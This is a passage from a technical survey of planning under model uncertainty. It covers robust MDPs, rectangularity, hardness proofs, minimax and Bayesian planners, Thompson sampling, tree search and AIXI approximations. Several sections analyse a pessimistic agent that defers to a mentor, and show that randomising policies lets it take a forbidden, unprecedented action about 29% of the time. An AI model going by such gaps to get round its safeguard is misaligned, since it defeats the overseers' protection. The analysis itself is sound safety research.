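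Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state probabilities that the uncertainty set allows for action $a$ in state $s$. In the equation, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. This is correct if the set is rectangular, which means that any allowed choice in one place can be combined with any allowed choice elsewhere, just as any width in a rectangle can be combined with any height. A set is sa-rectangular if the choices are independent across all states and actions, and s-rectangular if they are independent between states but may be linked between the actions in one state.

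Without rectangularity, the best action in one state can depend on what would have happened in another. Grand-Clément gives an example with an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent starts in one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, its best action gives a reward of $1-p$. In the second, it can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept and get $2p-1$. If the second situation were the only one, the agent should decline, because accepting gives $-1$ if $p$ is 0. But the first situation gives 1 if $p$ is 0, which offsets that loss. Accepting the gamble half the time therefore guarantees an average of 1/4, while always declining guarantees only 0. Planning backward doesn't find this better policy because it treats the second situation separately.

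Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which backward calculation gives the right worst case in general. A few other sets work if the reward never depends on the next state, but one can always replace them with rectangular sets that give the same answers.

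If a planner uses the equation on a set that isn't rectangular, it exactly solves a different problem. Grand-Clément shows that in this problem the adversary may choose new probabilities at every step, after seeing the state and the action. This adversary can do as much harm as one who chooses only once from the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. Planning against this stronger adversary is easier than planning against one who chooses once from the original set.

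### The price of a new worst case at every step

The rectangular set can be much larger than the original set. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball of models around an estimate with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. As the number of states grows, the ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially. Most of the remaining volume lies near the corners, where the estimate is badly wrong in every state at once.

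Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, made a similar point and proposed limiting the number of states in which the estimate may be wrong. Suppose there are 100 states and each state's estimate has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Their bound shows that no more than five estimates are wrong with at least 99% probability, whereas a rectangular set guards against errors in all 100.

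An adversary who can change the model at every step also makes learning useless. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers without knowing which is which. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the agent then returns to the levers. If the levers stay the same, the agent can pick one at random the first time, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees 90.5% of the highest possible return. If the adversary may swap the levers every time, the agent can do no better than keep choosing at random, which guarantees 50%.

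*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same complaint, that robust policies are too cautious when the unknown model is fixed and the agent can learn about it. The paper proposes computing a small portfolio of policies in advance and choosing among them as evidence comes in. It measures a portfolio by its regret, which is how far its best member falls short of the best policy for the true model, in the worst case over models. In one example, an actuator (a device that carries out movements) slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and a calibration that is off by $x$ succeeds with probability $1-x^2$. The best single calibration has a regret of 1/4, a portfolio of three has a regret of 1/16, and a portfolio of five has a regret of 1/64.

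The approach does the heavy computation before the agent starts, but it is still hard. Even for sa-rectangular sets, checking that a given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard, which in practice is as bad as NP-hard. The regret figure also applies only if the agent ends up with the best of its policies. The agent may have to try others first, which is acceptable for an actuator but not if one of the policies leads into a trap.

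### What makes a fixed worst case hard

If one model must hold throughout and the set isn't rectangular, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this by Joel Goh and coauthors. The states are points in a network, and the agent moves along the links at random and is rewarded only at the starting point. The adversary chooses the probabilities to make the agent return to the start as rarely as possible. The probabilities leading into each state must also sum to 1, so the probabilities at different states depend on each other and the set isn't rectangular. With $n$ points, the lowest conceivable total discounted reward is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can achieve it only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete.

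In the model of Mannor and colleagues, at most $D$ states deviate from the estimate. They show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given worst-case value in this model is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment between two possibilities. They reduce from Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether a given number of points in a network can touch every link. The proof requires uncertain transitions and an adversary that fixes the deviating states in advance. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem takes polynomial time, provided that one can efficiently find the worst reward in each state's set.

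The problem also becomes tractable if the adversary decides at each step whether to deviate, up to $D$ times in total, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The planner then adds the number of deviations left to the state and works backward as usual. But this doesn't help an agent that can't see which model is in force, because it doesn't know how many deviations are left.

Evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard for a convex, s-rectangular set if rewards and transitions vary together. Grand-Clément shows this by a reduction from the Clique problem, using a proof found by ChatGPT. The agent makes one move in a network, and the adversary chooses the probability $x_j$ that it lands on point $j$. The reward there is minus the total probability of the points linked to $j$, so the expected reward is $-\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} x_i x_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are linked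 and 0 otherwise. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest value the adversary can reach is $-1 + 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other. Computing the worst case therefore gives $\omega$, which is NP-hard to find. The proof depends on a reward that varies with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, backward calculation works for convex s-rectangular sets.

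Planning is hard over some uncertainty sets but may not be over others. Kumar and colleagues point out that the general hardness proof builds its sets from many linear constraints, so it doesn't cover a ball around an estimate. They developed the first algorithms for evaluating a policy over such balls, and in their experiments these algorithms did much better than brute-force search. They call the problem "potentially tractable" but haven't proved that it can be solved in polynomial time.

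### When the set is a finite list

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a finite list of $K$ models, so one can find the worst case of a fixed policy by computing its value under each model and taking the lowest. The Hamiltonian-cycle and Clique results don't apply, because they assume an adversary who can choose from infinitely many models defined by a few constraints. The Vertex Cover result doesn't apply in practice either, because it involves a set of models too large to list. If 50 out of 100 states may deviate, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose them.

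Finding the best policy is harder. Grand-Clément reports that it is NP-hard even for two known transition models with the same rewards. Maximising the average of the two values is also NP-hard, so taking the minimum isn't the only source of difficulty.

If the models on the list differ only in their rewards, the best randomised policy can be found in polynomial time by solving a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints). The copies in the precedent theorem partly fit this case, because they differ from the true environment only in ending all reward after an event. But their rewards depend on which events have already happened, so the state has to record those events. With 20 events, this can multiply the number of states by $2^{20}$, or about a million.

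All these results measure the work against the number of states. With history-based models nothing recurs, so it is more natural to measure it against the number of possible histories up to the planning horizon. On that measure, a single minimum over the list is tractable for randomised policies. For a complete history $h$, let $x(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in it, $\nu(h)$ the product of the probabilities that model $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards, and $G(h)$ the discounted reward. The planner solves

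$$\max_{x,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_h x(h)\,\nu(h)\,G(h) \ \text{ for every model } \nu \text{ on the list}$$

with further linear constraints that make $x$ consistent from one step to the next. Game theorists use the same device for card games. This is a linear program with one main constraint for each model and a number of variables proportional to the number of histories. With eight possibilities per step, planning six steps ahead means about 262,000 histories, which an ordinary solver may be able to handle. At 459 steps it is hopeless, but so is any other method that lists the histories. For a planner of this kind, looking ahead is the main cost, and the minimum adds comparatively little.

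Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only deterministic policies, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the agent first sees one of $n$ equally likely numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and then goes left or right. Under model 1, the reward is the number it saw if it goes left and zero if it goes right. Under model 2, the rewards are swapped. A deterministic policy goes left for some numbers and right for the rest, and its worst-case expected reward is highest when the two groups have sums as close as possible. Deciding whether the sums can be equal is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete, though it's only hard in practice when the numbers have many digits. An agent that may randomise can toss a coin every time, which guarantees an expected reward of half the average number. Cohen and Hutter remark that some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this is guaranteed only in a single environment,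 not for a minimum over several.

### One worst model or a new one at every step

Cohen and Hutter define their agent by a single minimum over models for each whole policy, but the planning algorithm in their appendix takes a new minimum at every step. Consider a two-step world without discounting. Under model 1, an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 at the first step and, independently, with probability 0.1 at the second. Under model 2, the probabilities are reversed. Taking the action twice has an expected total reward of 1.0 under either model, so its value under the definition is 1.0. The algorithm starts with the second step, where the lowest expected reward is 0.1 (from model 1), and then adds the lowest for the first step, which is also 0.1 (from model 2). The total is 0.2, which neither model predicts.

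The gap can be even wider. With ten models and ten steps, each model might predict a reward of 0 at a different step and 1 at all the others. Minimizing the total reward over the models gives 9, while minimizing the reward separately at each step gives a total of 0.

This can change what the agent does. If the two-step world also has a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.15, the algorithm chooses it both times, for a total of 0.3. Under the definition, the agent begins with the risky action, because taking it twice is worth 1.0 in the worst case. The best plan that starts with the safe action is worth 0.3 under the definition, so choosing it first loses 0.7. The algorithm's error allowance $\varepsilon$ doesn't cover this loss, because it accounts only for cutting off the plan at a finite horizon.

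But the agent in the definition recalculates at every step and counts only future rewards, so it can abandon its earlier plan. For example, if the two models start with equal weight and β is 0.95, both are still in the set after the first result. At the second step the risky action has a worst case of 0.1, so the agent switches to the safe one. If model 2 is true, the agent's expected total is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 that the algorithm guarantees. The guarantee of 1.0 was for an agent that commits to a plan. The algorithm avoids this inconsistency by taking a new minimum at every step, which means it plans for what it will actually choose later, as long as the set of models stays the same.

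The algorithm's value for a plan can't be higher than the single minimum over the same horizon, because an adversary who may change models can also choose not to. Apart from the error of cutting off the plan, an agent using the algorithm therefore defers to the mentor at least as readily as one following the definition. In the lever example, the algorithm gives both levers a value of 0, because each leads to the empty room in some model, so the agent asks the mentor. Under the definition, the agent could try one lever and switch if necessary, which guarantees 81% of the highest return even without randomising. Here the extra caution leads to only one question, because the mentor's first choice reveals which lever works. If the models differed only slightly in their probabilities, the agent could need to ask many questions.

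### What the algorithm keeps of the two theorems

The safety argument still works for the algorithm. If an action would cause an unprecedented event $E$ and the set contains the copy in which $E$ ends all reward, an adversary who chooses a new model at every step can choose this copy every time. The action's value is therefore 0, as under the definition, and the agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor. A finite planning horizon doesn't change this, because every reward in the sum is 0. The probability in the precedent theorem is also unchanged, because Cohen and Hutter's bound on the copy's chance of staying in the set holds for every policy.

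The proof that the agent comes to match its mentor doesn't apply as written when the agent takes a new minimum over the models at every step. The proof relies on each model in the set coming to predict correctly, but the repeated minimum evaluates the plan under a composite that follows different models after different histories. This composite may not be in the set, and the convergence result doesn't cover it.

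The proof may be repairable. If every model's predictions for the next step were within $\delta$ of the truth after every history in the plan, the composite's value would be within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value, or $100\,\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.99. Cohen and Hutter proved a weaker result, that the models come to agree about what is likely to happen. They may still disagree after unlikely histories. A repair would have to show that these disagreements have little total effect on the composite's value when the adversary can exploit all of them.

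### Turning the minimum into Bayesian planning

A planner can also handle the single minimum by solving a series of Bayesian problems. Suppose the agent may randomise. Grand-Clément shows that the possible combinations of values under the $K$ models then form a convex set: for any two policies there is a third whose value under every model lies halfway between theirs. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games therefore applies, and gives

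$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V_\nu^\pi \;=\; \min_{w}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi$$

where $w$ ranges over all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 among the models. The right-hand side is the Bayes-optimal value under the least favourable weights. In the example with models A, B and C, putting all the weight on C is least favourable. The best action is then the cautious one, with a value of 0.6, as under the max-min rule. The posterior weight of C was only 0.1, which shows how far these weights can be from the agent's beliefs.

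The multiplicative-weights method, a standard way to solve zero-sum games, finds such weights step by step. It starts with equal weights. In each round, a Bayes-optimal planner finds the best policy $\pi_i$ for the current weights, and the method then shifts weight toward the models under which this policy does badly:

$$w_{i+1}(\nu) \ \propto\ w_i(\nu)\, e^{-\eta\, V_\nu^{\pi_i}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. After $n$ rounds, the agent picks one of the $n$ policies uniformly at random and follows it.

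To see how good this is, let $v^*$ be the max-min value. In every round, the planner's average value is at least $v^*$, because some policy reaches $v^*$ under every model and so under any weights. The standard bound for the method says that, for a suitable $\eta$, the total of these averages is at most $\sqrt{n \ln K / 2}$ higher than the total value of the same policies under the worst single model. Dividing by $n$ gives

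$$\min_{\nu}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_\nu^{\pi_i} \ \ge\ v^* - \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

The worst case of the random choice is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For 1,000 models and an error of 0.05, that is 1,382 calls to the planner, with $\eta = 0.2$. If the planner is approximate, its error adds to $\varepsilon$.

The number of calls grows slowly with the number of models, so a million models take only twice as many calls as a thousand. Greater accuracy takes more calls. For an error of 0.01 and 1,000 models, the method needs about 34,500. Each call must account for all $K$ models, because any of them may gain weight, and the method must then evaluate the new policy under every one. In the 50-bit example, the set had room for about $10^{15}$ copies. The method would need only 6,908 calls for an error of 0.05, but each would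 have to deal with $10^{15}$ models.

An advantage of the method is that a model's low probability is no longer a problem once the model is on the list, though the method can't add missing models. Suppose one of 1,000 models gives the current policies a value of 0 and the others all give them 0.6. After 58 rounds, that model has as much weight as the other 999 together, however small its posterior weight was, so a planner that samples models according to these weights would draw it about half the time.

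### What randomising loses

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on deterministic policies. Suppose the agent has two actions. The theorem should forbid the first, which would cause an unprecedented event. The second is also unprecedented in some way. Model 1 is the true environment. Model 2 is a copy of model 1 in which the first action ends all reward, and model 3 is a copy in which the second action does.

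| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best mixture | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Both actions have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent asks the mentor when the best worst-case value it can get is 0, so a deterministic agent asks. An agent that may randomise can get a higher worst-case value. If it takes the forbidden action with probability $q$, its value is $0.4(1-q)$ under model 2 and $q$ under model 3. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $q = 0.4/1.4 \approx 0.29$. The worst-case value is then positive, so the agent doesn't ask the mentor and takes the forbidden action about 29% of the time.

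The safety proof fails because a policy that only sometimes causes the event still earns some reward under the copy. Under the max-min rule, such a policy is a sensible hedge between two possible disasters. These cases may be common, because when β is close to 1 the set contains copies for a great many events, and almost anything the agent does may be unprecedented in some respect.

A designer can restore safety by letting the agent randomise only in its plans for later steps. The agent runs the multiplicative-weights method separately for each possible first action, with the planner restricted to policies that begin with that action. It then takes the action whose plan has the best worst case, or asks the mentor if every plan's worst case is 0. A plan that begins by causing $E$ earns nothing under the copy, however much it randomises afterwards, so its worst case is exactly 0. The method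 finds this value despite its approximation error, because it evaluates the plan under every model on the list, including the copy. The error may give a harmless action a computed worst case of 0, but then the agent only asks the mentor more often than necessary.

With five actions, this takes 6,910 planner calls per step instead of 1,382. The proof about matching the mentor would again have to be reworked, because the agent replans at every step and may not carry out the randomised plan it evaluated.

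## Algorithms that plan with Bayesian beliefs

The multiplicative-weights method calls a Bayes-optimal planner more than a thousand times, so it only helps someone who has such a planner. Exact Bayes-optimal planning is very hard, but researchers have worked on approximations for decades, and some run on an ordinary computer.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Suppose the environment is a finite Markov decision process, but the agent doesn't know which one. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process handles this by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, call the combination of the environment's state $s$ and the agent's posterior $p$ a hyperstate. Each action leads to a new state $s'$ with a probability that the agent can calculate by averaging over its models $\theta$, and Bayes'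 rule then fixes the new posterior $p'$. The enlarged problem therefore has no unknown probabilities, and the agent can work backward from the last step as usual:

$$V_h(s,p) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s',p') \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $T_\theta$ gives the transition probabilities under model $\theta$, and $h$ counts the steps. The best policy for this enlarged problem is the Bayes-optimal policy.

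An agent that solves this equation needs no separate rule for when to explore. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.55, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability that the agent considers equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the known machine is better, with an expected payoff of 0.55 against 0.5. With two pulls left, the agent should try the unknown machine first. If it pays, the chance that it pays again is 2/3, so the agent stays with it. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to the known machine. The expected total is 1.108, compared with 1.10 for pulling the known machine twice.

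### When counts can replace the history

Now suppose both machines are unknown. Each pull has four possibilities (two machines, each of which may pay or not), so after 100 pulls there are $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{60}$. But if the machines pay with fixed probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the order of the results doesn't matter. A history with $s_i$ wins and $f_i$ losses on machine $i$ has probability

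$$\theta_1^{s_1}(1-\theta_1)^{f_1}\,\theta_2^{s_2}(1-\theta_2)^{f_2}$$

so the four counts determine the posterior. There are only $\binom{103}{3} = 176{,}851$ ways for four counts to sum to 100. To find the exact Bayes-optimal policy for all 100 pulls, a program has to evaluate about 4.4 million sets of counts, which takes seconds.

With ten machines there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ sets of counts after 100 pulls, too many to enumerate. Arumugam and Singh point out that bandits (problems with a single state, like these machines) are an exception, because a 1979 method by Gittins makes them tractable. If the agent plays forever with discounting, it can compute an index for each machine from that machine's counts alone and always pull the machine with the highest index. This works because a machine doesn't change while the agent plays another. The method doesn't extend to problems in which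 actions change the state.

Counts also summarise the history in a finite Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. The agent records how often each action led from each state to each possible next state. This makes the posterior easy to compute, but there are usually far too many possible sets of counts to plan over.

In a general class of models, the order of events matters. One model may predict that a machine stops paying after three losses in a row, and another that it pays on every prime-numbered pull. Cohen and Hutter's class contains many such models, so two histories with the same counts can lead to different posteriors. The models' next predictions can also depend on the whole history, so the agent generally has to remember all of it, not just the posterior weights.

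### A short list of models is still hard

Planning can still be hard when the agent has only a short list of fully specified models. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied this case in *MOMDPs* and called it a hidden-model Markov decision process. Their example is the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each gave a model of how the population would respond to four conservation measures. The manager can observe the population but doesn't know which expert is right.

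Deciding whether any policy reaches a given value within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning in partially observable environments in general. The proof uses a game like Twenty Questions, in which the player may ask a limited number of questions from a list and must then name the hidden item. Each item becomes a model, and each question becomes an action. Updating the beliefs is easy, but the best next question depends on the earlier answers and on which questions remain.

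Exact planning takes time even in small cases. With two population states and four models, the faster of two exact methods took 107 seconds to plan five steps ahead. An approximate method that calculates values only for a sample of beliefs did much better. For a version with 81 states and two models, it took 19 seconds to reach the point where another round changed the values by less than 0.001.

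A designer can simplify the problem by allowing only policies that ignore the past, as in a multi-model Markov decision process. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) report that finding the best such policy is still NP-hard. The agent also loses the ability to learn. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper about training language models to reason, gives an example in which a reward lies at one unknown leaf of a binary tree. An agent that remembers its failures can try the leaves one by one until it finds the reward. A deterministic policy without memory goes to the same leaf every time, so in a tree with ten levels its chance of ever succeeding is 1 in 1,024. Choosing at random improves the odds, but the chance of finding the reward within 1,024 attempts is still only about 63%.

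A finite list of possible models does help with goals that have no time limit, such as eventually reaching a target. Such problems are undecidable in partially observable environments in general. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives an algorithm for the case where the only hidden fact is which model on the list is true. It approximates the best probability of success to any precision, using polynomial memory if the input probabilities are written in unary (which makes the input long when they are very small) and exponential memory otherwise.

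The algorithm drops models as they become improbable, and an agent that averages over the models loses little by this. Bordais and Raskin prove that, for any threshold, some model's weight will probably fall below it after enough observations that distinguish between the models. In their card game, two thirds of the deck is of one type and the player has to guess which, so each card drawn doubles or halves the odds that a given type is the majority. Once only one model is left, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

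They also prove that the worst-case value over the list equals the lowest Bayesian value over all priors, which extends the minimax result to these goals. Running the Bayesian algorithm on a fine grid of priors therefore approximates the worst case, with the same bounds on memory. By this measure, neither ideal is harder than the other. Raskin (2026), in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, notes that approximating the Bayesian value is NP-hard even with two models. But the grid can be very large. In steps of 1%, it contains 5,151 priors over three models and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ over twenty.

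Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true model, whatever policy it follows. This offers another way to reduce computation, because after that point the agent only has to plan in one known environment. But the information horizon is infinite if the list includes both the true model and its copy from the precedent theorem, because a policy that avoids an event $E$ never distinguishes them.

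### Thompson sampling

Planning takes much less computation if the agent ignores its uncertainty while looking ahead, because beliefs are then no longer part of the state. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model at random from the posterior, finds the best policy for that model, and follows it for a while before updating the posterior and drawing again. If the model is a finite Markov decision process, planning takes polynomial time, though the agent still needs a posterior to draw from.

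Thompson sampling explores by drawing a model at random from its beliefs and acting as if that model were true. In the example with models A, B and C, the agent draws A or B 90% of the time and acts boldly, and it draws C the other 10% of the time and acts cautiously. It never inspects first, because an agent that treats one model as true has nothing to learn from inspecting. Its average reward is about 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

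The guarantee applies to an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restarts after each episode of $L$ steps. The Bayes regret after $T$ steps is the total reward the agent expects to have lost by not knowing the true model from the start. O’Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, reports that for Thompson sampling this is at most about $L^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while no algorithm can guarantee less than about $L\sqrt{SAT}$. The average loss per step therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. A wrong prior multiplies the bound by a factor that depends on how wrong it is, and the guarantee fails if the prior excludes models that might be true. The guarantee also depends on the restarts, which limit the loss from a trap to one episode.

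In general environments without restarts, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, though AIXI isn't. Asymptotic optimality has drawbacks as well as benefits if there are traps. Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent when Aslanides and colleagues tested both on a 10×10 grid with one hidden source of reward. The Thompson sampling agent would walk to wherever its sampled model placed the reward and wait there, but places more than six steps away were beyond its planning horizon. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision instead of the same number of simulations, because simulating one model takes less computation than simulating a mixture.

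Thompson sampling is unsuitable for finding a worst case. In the 50-bit example, the copy has weight of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, so the agent would draw it about once in $2 \times 10^{15}$ samples. Cohen and Hutter use Thompson sampling only to decide when to defer to the mentor, where probable models matter most.

### Tree search over beliefs

Monte Carlo tree search keeps beliefs in the plan but examines only a sample of possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a popular version, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). The planner simulates many futures from the current hyperstate and builds a tree of the situations it reaches, with the average reward that followed each action. A common rule for choosing the next action to simulate in situation $h$ is to take the one with the highest

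$$\hat V(h,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

where $\hat V$ is the average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds the new situation, finishes the simulation with a simple policy such as random actions, and updates the averages along the path.

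BAMCP draws one model from the posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. Over many simulations, each future comes up as often as it would under the full mixture, so the planner doesn't need to update its beliefs inside the tree. Unlike Thompson sampling, BAMCP chooses actions using averages over all the draws. With 500 simulations in the three-model example, it draws A about 350 times, B about 100 times and C about 50 times. After an inspection, the three models lead to separate branches, where the planner can find the best action for each, so the estimated value of inspecting includes the benefit of the information gained.

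This method mainly reduces the computation needed to look ahead. Aslanides and colleagues used 600 simulations of six steps in place of a search with nearly $2 \times 10^{14}$ branches. The estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values up to the planning horizon as the number of simulations grows, but we can't infer from this how accurate they are after 600. A pessimistic agent that needs a model with a weight of one in a million would almost never sample it.

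The 2026 paper on temporal logic extends the method to tasks such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C", and saves time by ending a simulation with a value of 0 as soon as the task has failed. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) extends it with a learned summary of the agent's beliefs at each point in the tree. This planner did much better than the alternatives in the problems with the highest-dimensional beliefs, even without search. It relies on known dynamics, so it helps an agent that is unsure of the current state more than one that doesn't know how the world works.

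### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues combined tree search with a fast way to average over a huge class of models. They called the result the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces AIXI's programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the agent's experience from the most recent bits and may look further back in some situations than in others. There are 458,330 possible trees that look back at most five bits and about 210 billion that look back at most six. In most tests the agent looked back 96 bits.

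A method called context-tree weighting averages over all of these trees without listing them. For every string of recent bits, or context $n$, the agent counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives a 1 the probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Multiplying these predictions together as the data arrive gives $P_{\text{count}}(n)$, the probability of all the bits seen in that context. The agent then combines short and long contexts:

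$$P(n) = \tfrac12 P_{\text{count}}(n) + \tfrac12 P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

The first term uses only the context $n$. The second uses one earlier bit as well, which splits $n$ into the cases $n0$ and $n1$. At the maximum depth, $P(n)$ is $P_{\text{count}}(n)$. Multiplying out the formula gives one term for every possible tree, and larger trees get less weight, much as AIXI gives less weight to longer programs.

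Suppose the agent sees eight bits that strictly alternate. A tree that ignores the past assigns them a probability of about 0.001, and one that looks at the last bit assigns them about 0.075. If these are the only two trees, the second then has 98.6% of the weight. Each new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent past, so the algorithm can update the exact average in time proportional to the depth of the tree, whereas a direct sum would take time proportional to the number of trees.

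The agent plans by simulating futures bit by bit from this average. It updates the counts during each simulation, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn, and undoes the changes afterward. Veness and colleagues let the agent learn while taking many random actions, then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without random actions. They also tested a simpler planner that averages the results of random simulations for each first action and builds no tree.

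| Test | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | Without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
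| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every test where they could be run. Using the tree to plan several steps ahead mattered most in the extended tiger problem, where the agent must listen while sitting down to learn which door hides a tiger, then stand up before opening the other door. In most of the other tests, planning ahead mattered less than learning an accurate model.

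The ninth test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The guarantees cover environments in which the next step depends on a limited stretch of recent history, in a way that never changes. In these environments, the predicted value of any fixed policy converges to its true value. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its long-run average reward should approach the best possible, though Veness and colleagues say their argument for this "isn't completely rigorous". They expected the agent to fail on real images or sound. The agent also needed random actions while it learned, because its planning horizon of only 2 to 12 steps was too short to capture the long-term benefit of exploring.

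Monte Carlo AIXI restricts its model class to make the posterior easier to compute, and uses sampling to make looking ahead easier. Neither approximation gives a pessimist what it needs. Context-tree weighting is fast because it adds up the trees' predictions, but a pessimist has to know the value of a plan under each tree separately. The class also lacks the copies that the precedent theorem requires, because no tree starts out certain that an unprecedented event will end all reward. In a context that has never occurred, a tree either relies on shorter contexts or gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

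### Predicting rewards without looking ahead

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still described the algorithms for approximating AIXI as impractical. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoids the search through futures by predicting its rewards directly and taking the action with the highest prediction. It averages over many possible predictors of reward, as AIXI averages over environments. The exact agent is as idealised as AIXI, but the paper also includes experiments with a computable version.

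AIQI learns slowly because it has to wait to see whether a prediction was right. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must wait for the effective horizon of 459 steps. To avoid training on rewards it hasn't yet seen, it uses at least 459 predictors and trains each on only one step in every 459 or more. After a million steps, each predictor has been trained on at most about 2,200 results.

The proof that AIQI does nearly as well as possible in the long run assumes that its predictors include the true one. This is difficult to ensure, because the rewards depend on the agent's own future behaviour, which depends on its predictors. The agent also takes random actions with a fixed probability forever, so if it keeps getting the chance to take a single action that can lead into a trap, it will eventually take it.

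## Neural networks trained to act as a Bayesian would

The planners in the previous section compute with beliefs while the agent acts. A neural network can do most of this computation in advance. Researchers train it on many tasks drawn from some distribution, and it then adapts to a new task from what it observes, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training pushes the network toward the answers Bayes' rule would give, even though nobody programs the rule into it.

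### Why training on many tasks leads to the posterior average

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive this first for prediction. Each task $\theta$ has a weight $w(\theta)$ and gives every sequence $x$ a probability $P_\theta(x)$. Training draws a task, then a sequence from that task, and shows the network only the sequence. The network predicts one symbol at a time, and its predictions multiply to a probability $q(x)$ for the whole sequence. Its log loss is $-\log q(x)$, which is large if the network gave a low probability to what happened. The expected loss is

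$$L(q) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x P_\theta(x)\,[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x \xi(x)\log q(x)$$

where $\xi(x) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)P_\theta(x)$ is the mixture of all the tasks. The individual tasks drop out because the network never sees which one it is in. To find the best $q$, subtract the loss that the mixture itself would have:

$$L(q) - L(\xi) = -\sum_x \xi(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\xi(x)} \ \ge\ -\log\sum_x q(x) = 0$$

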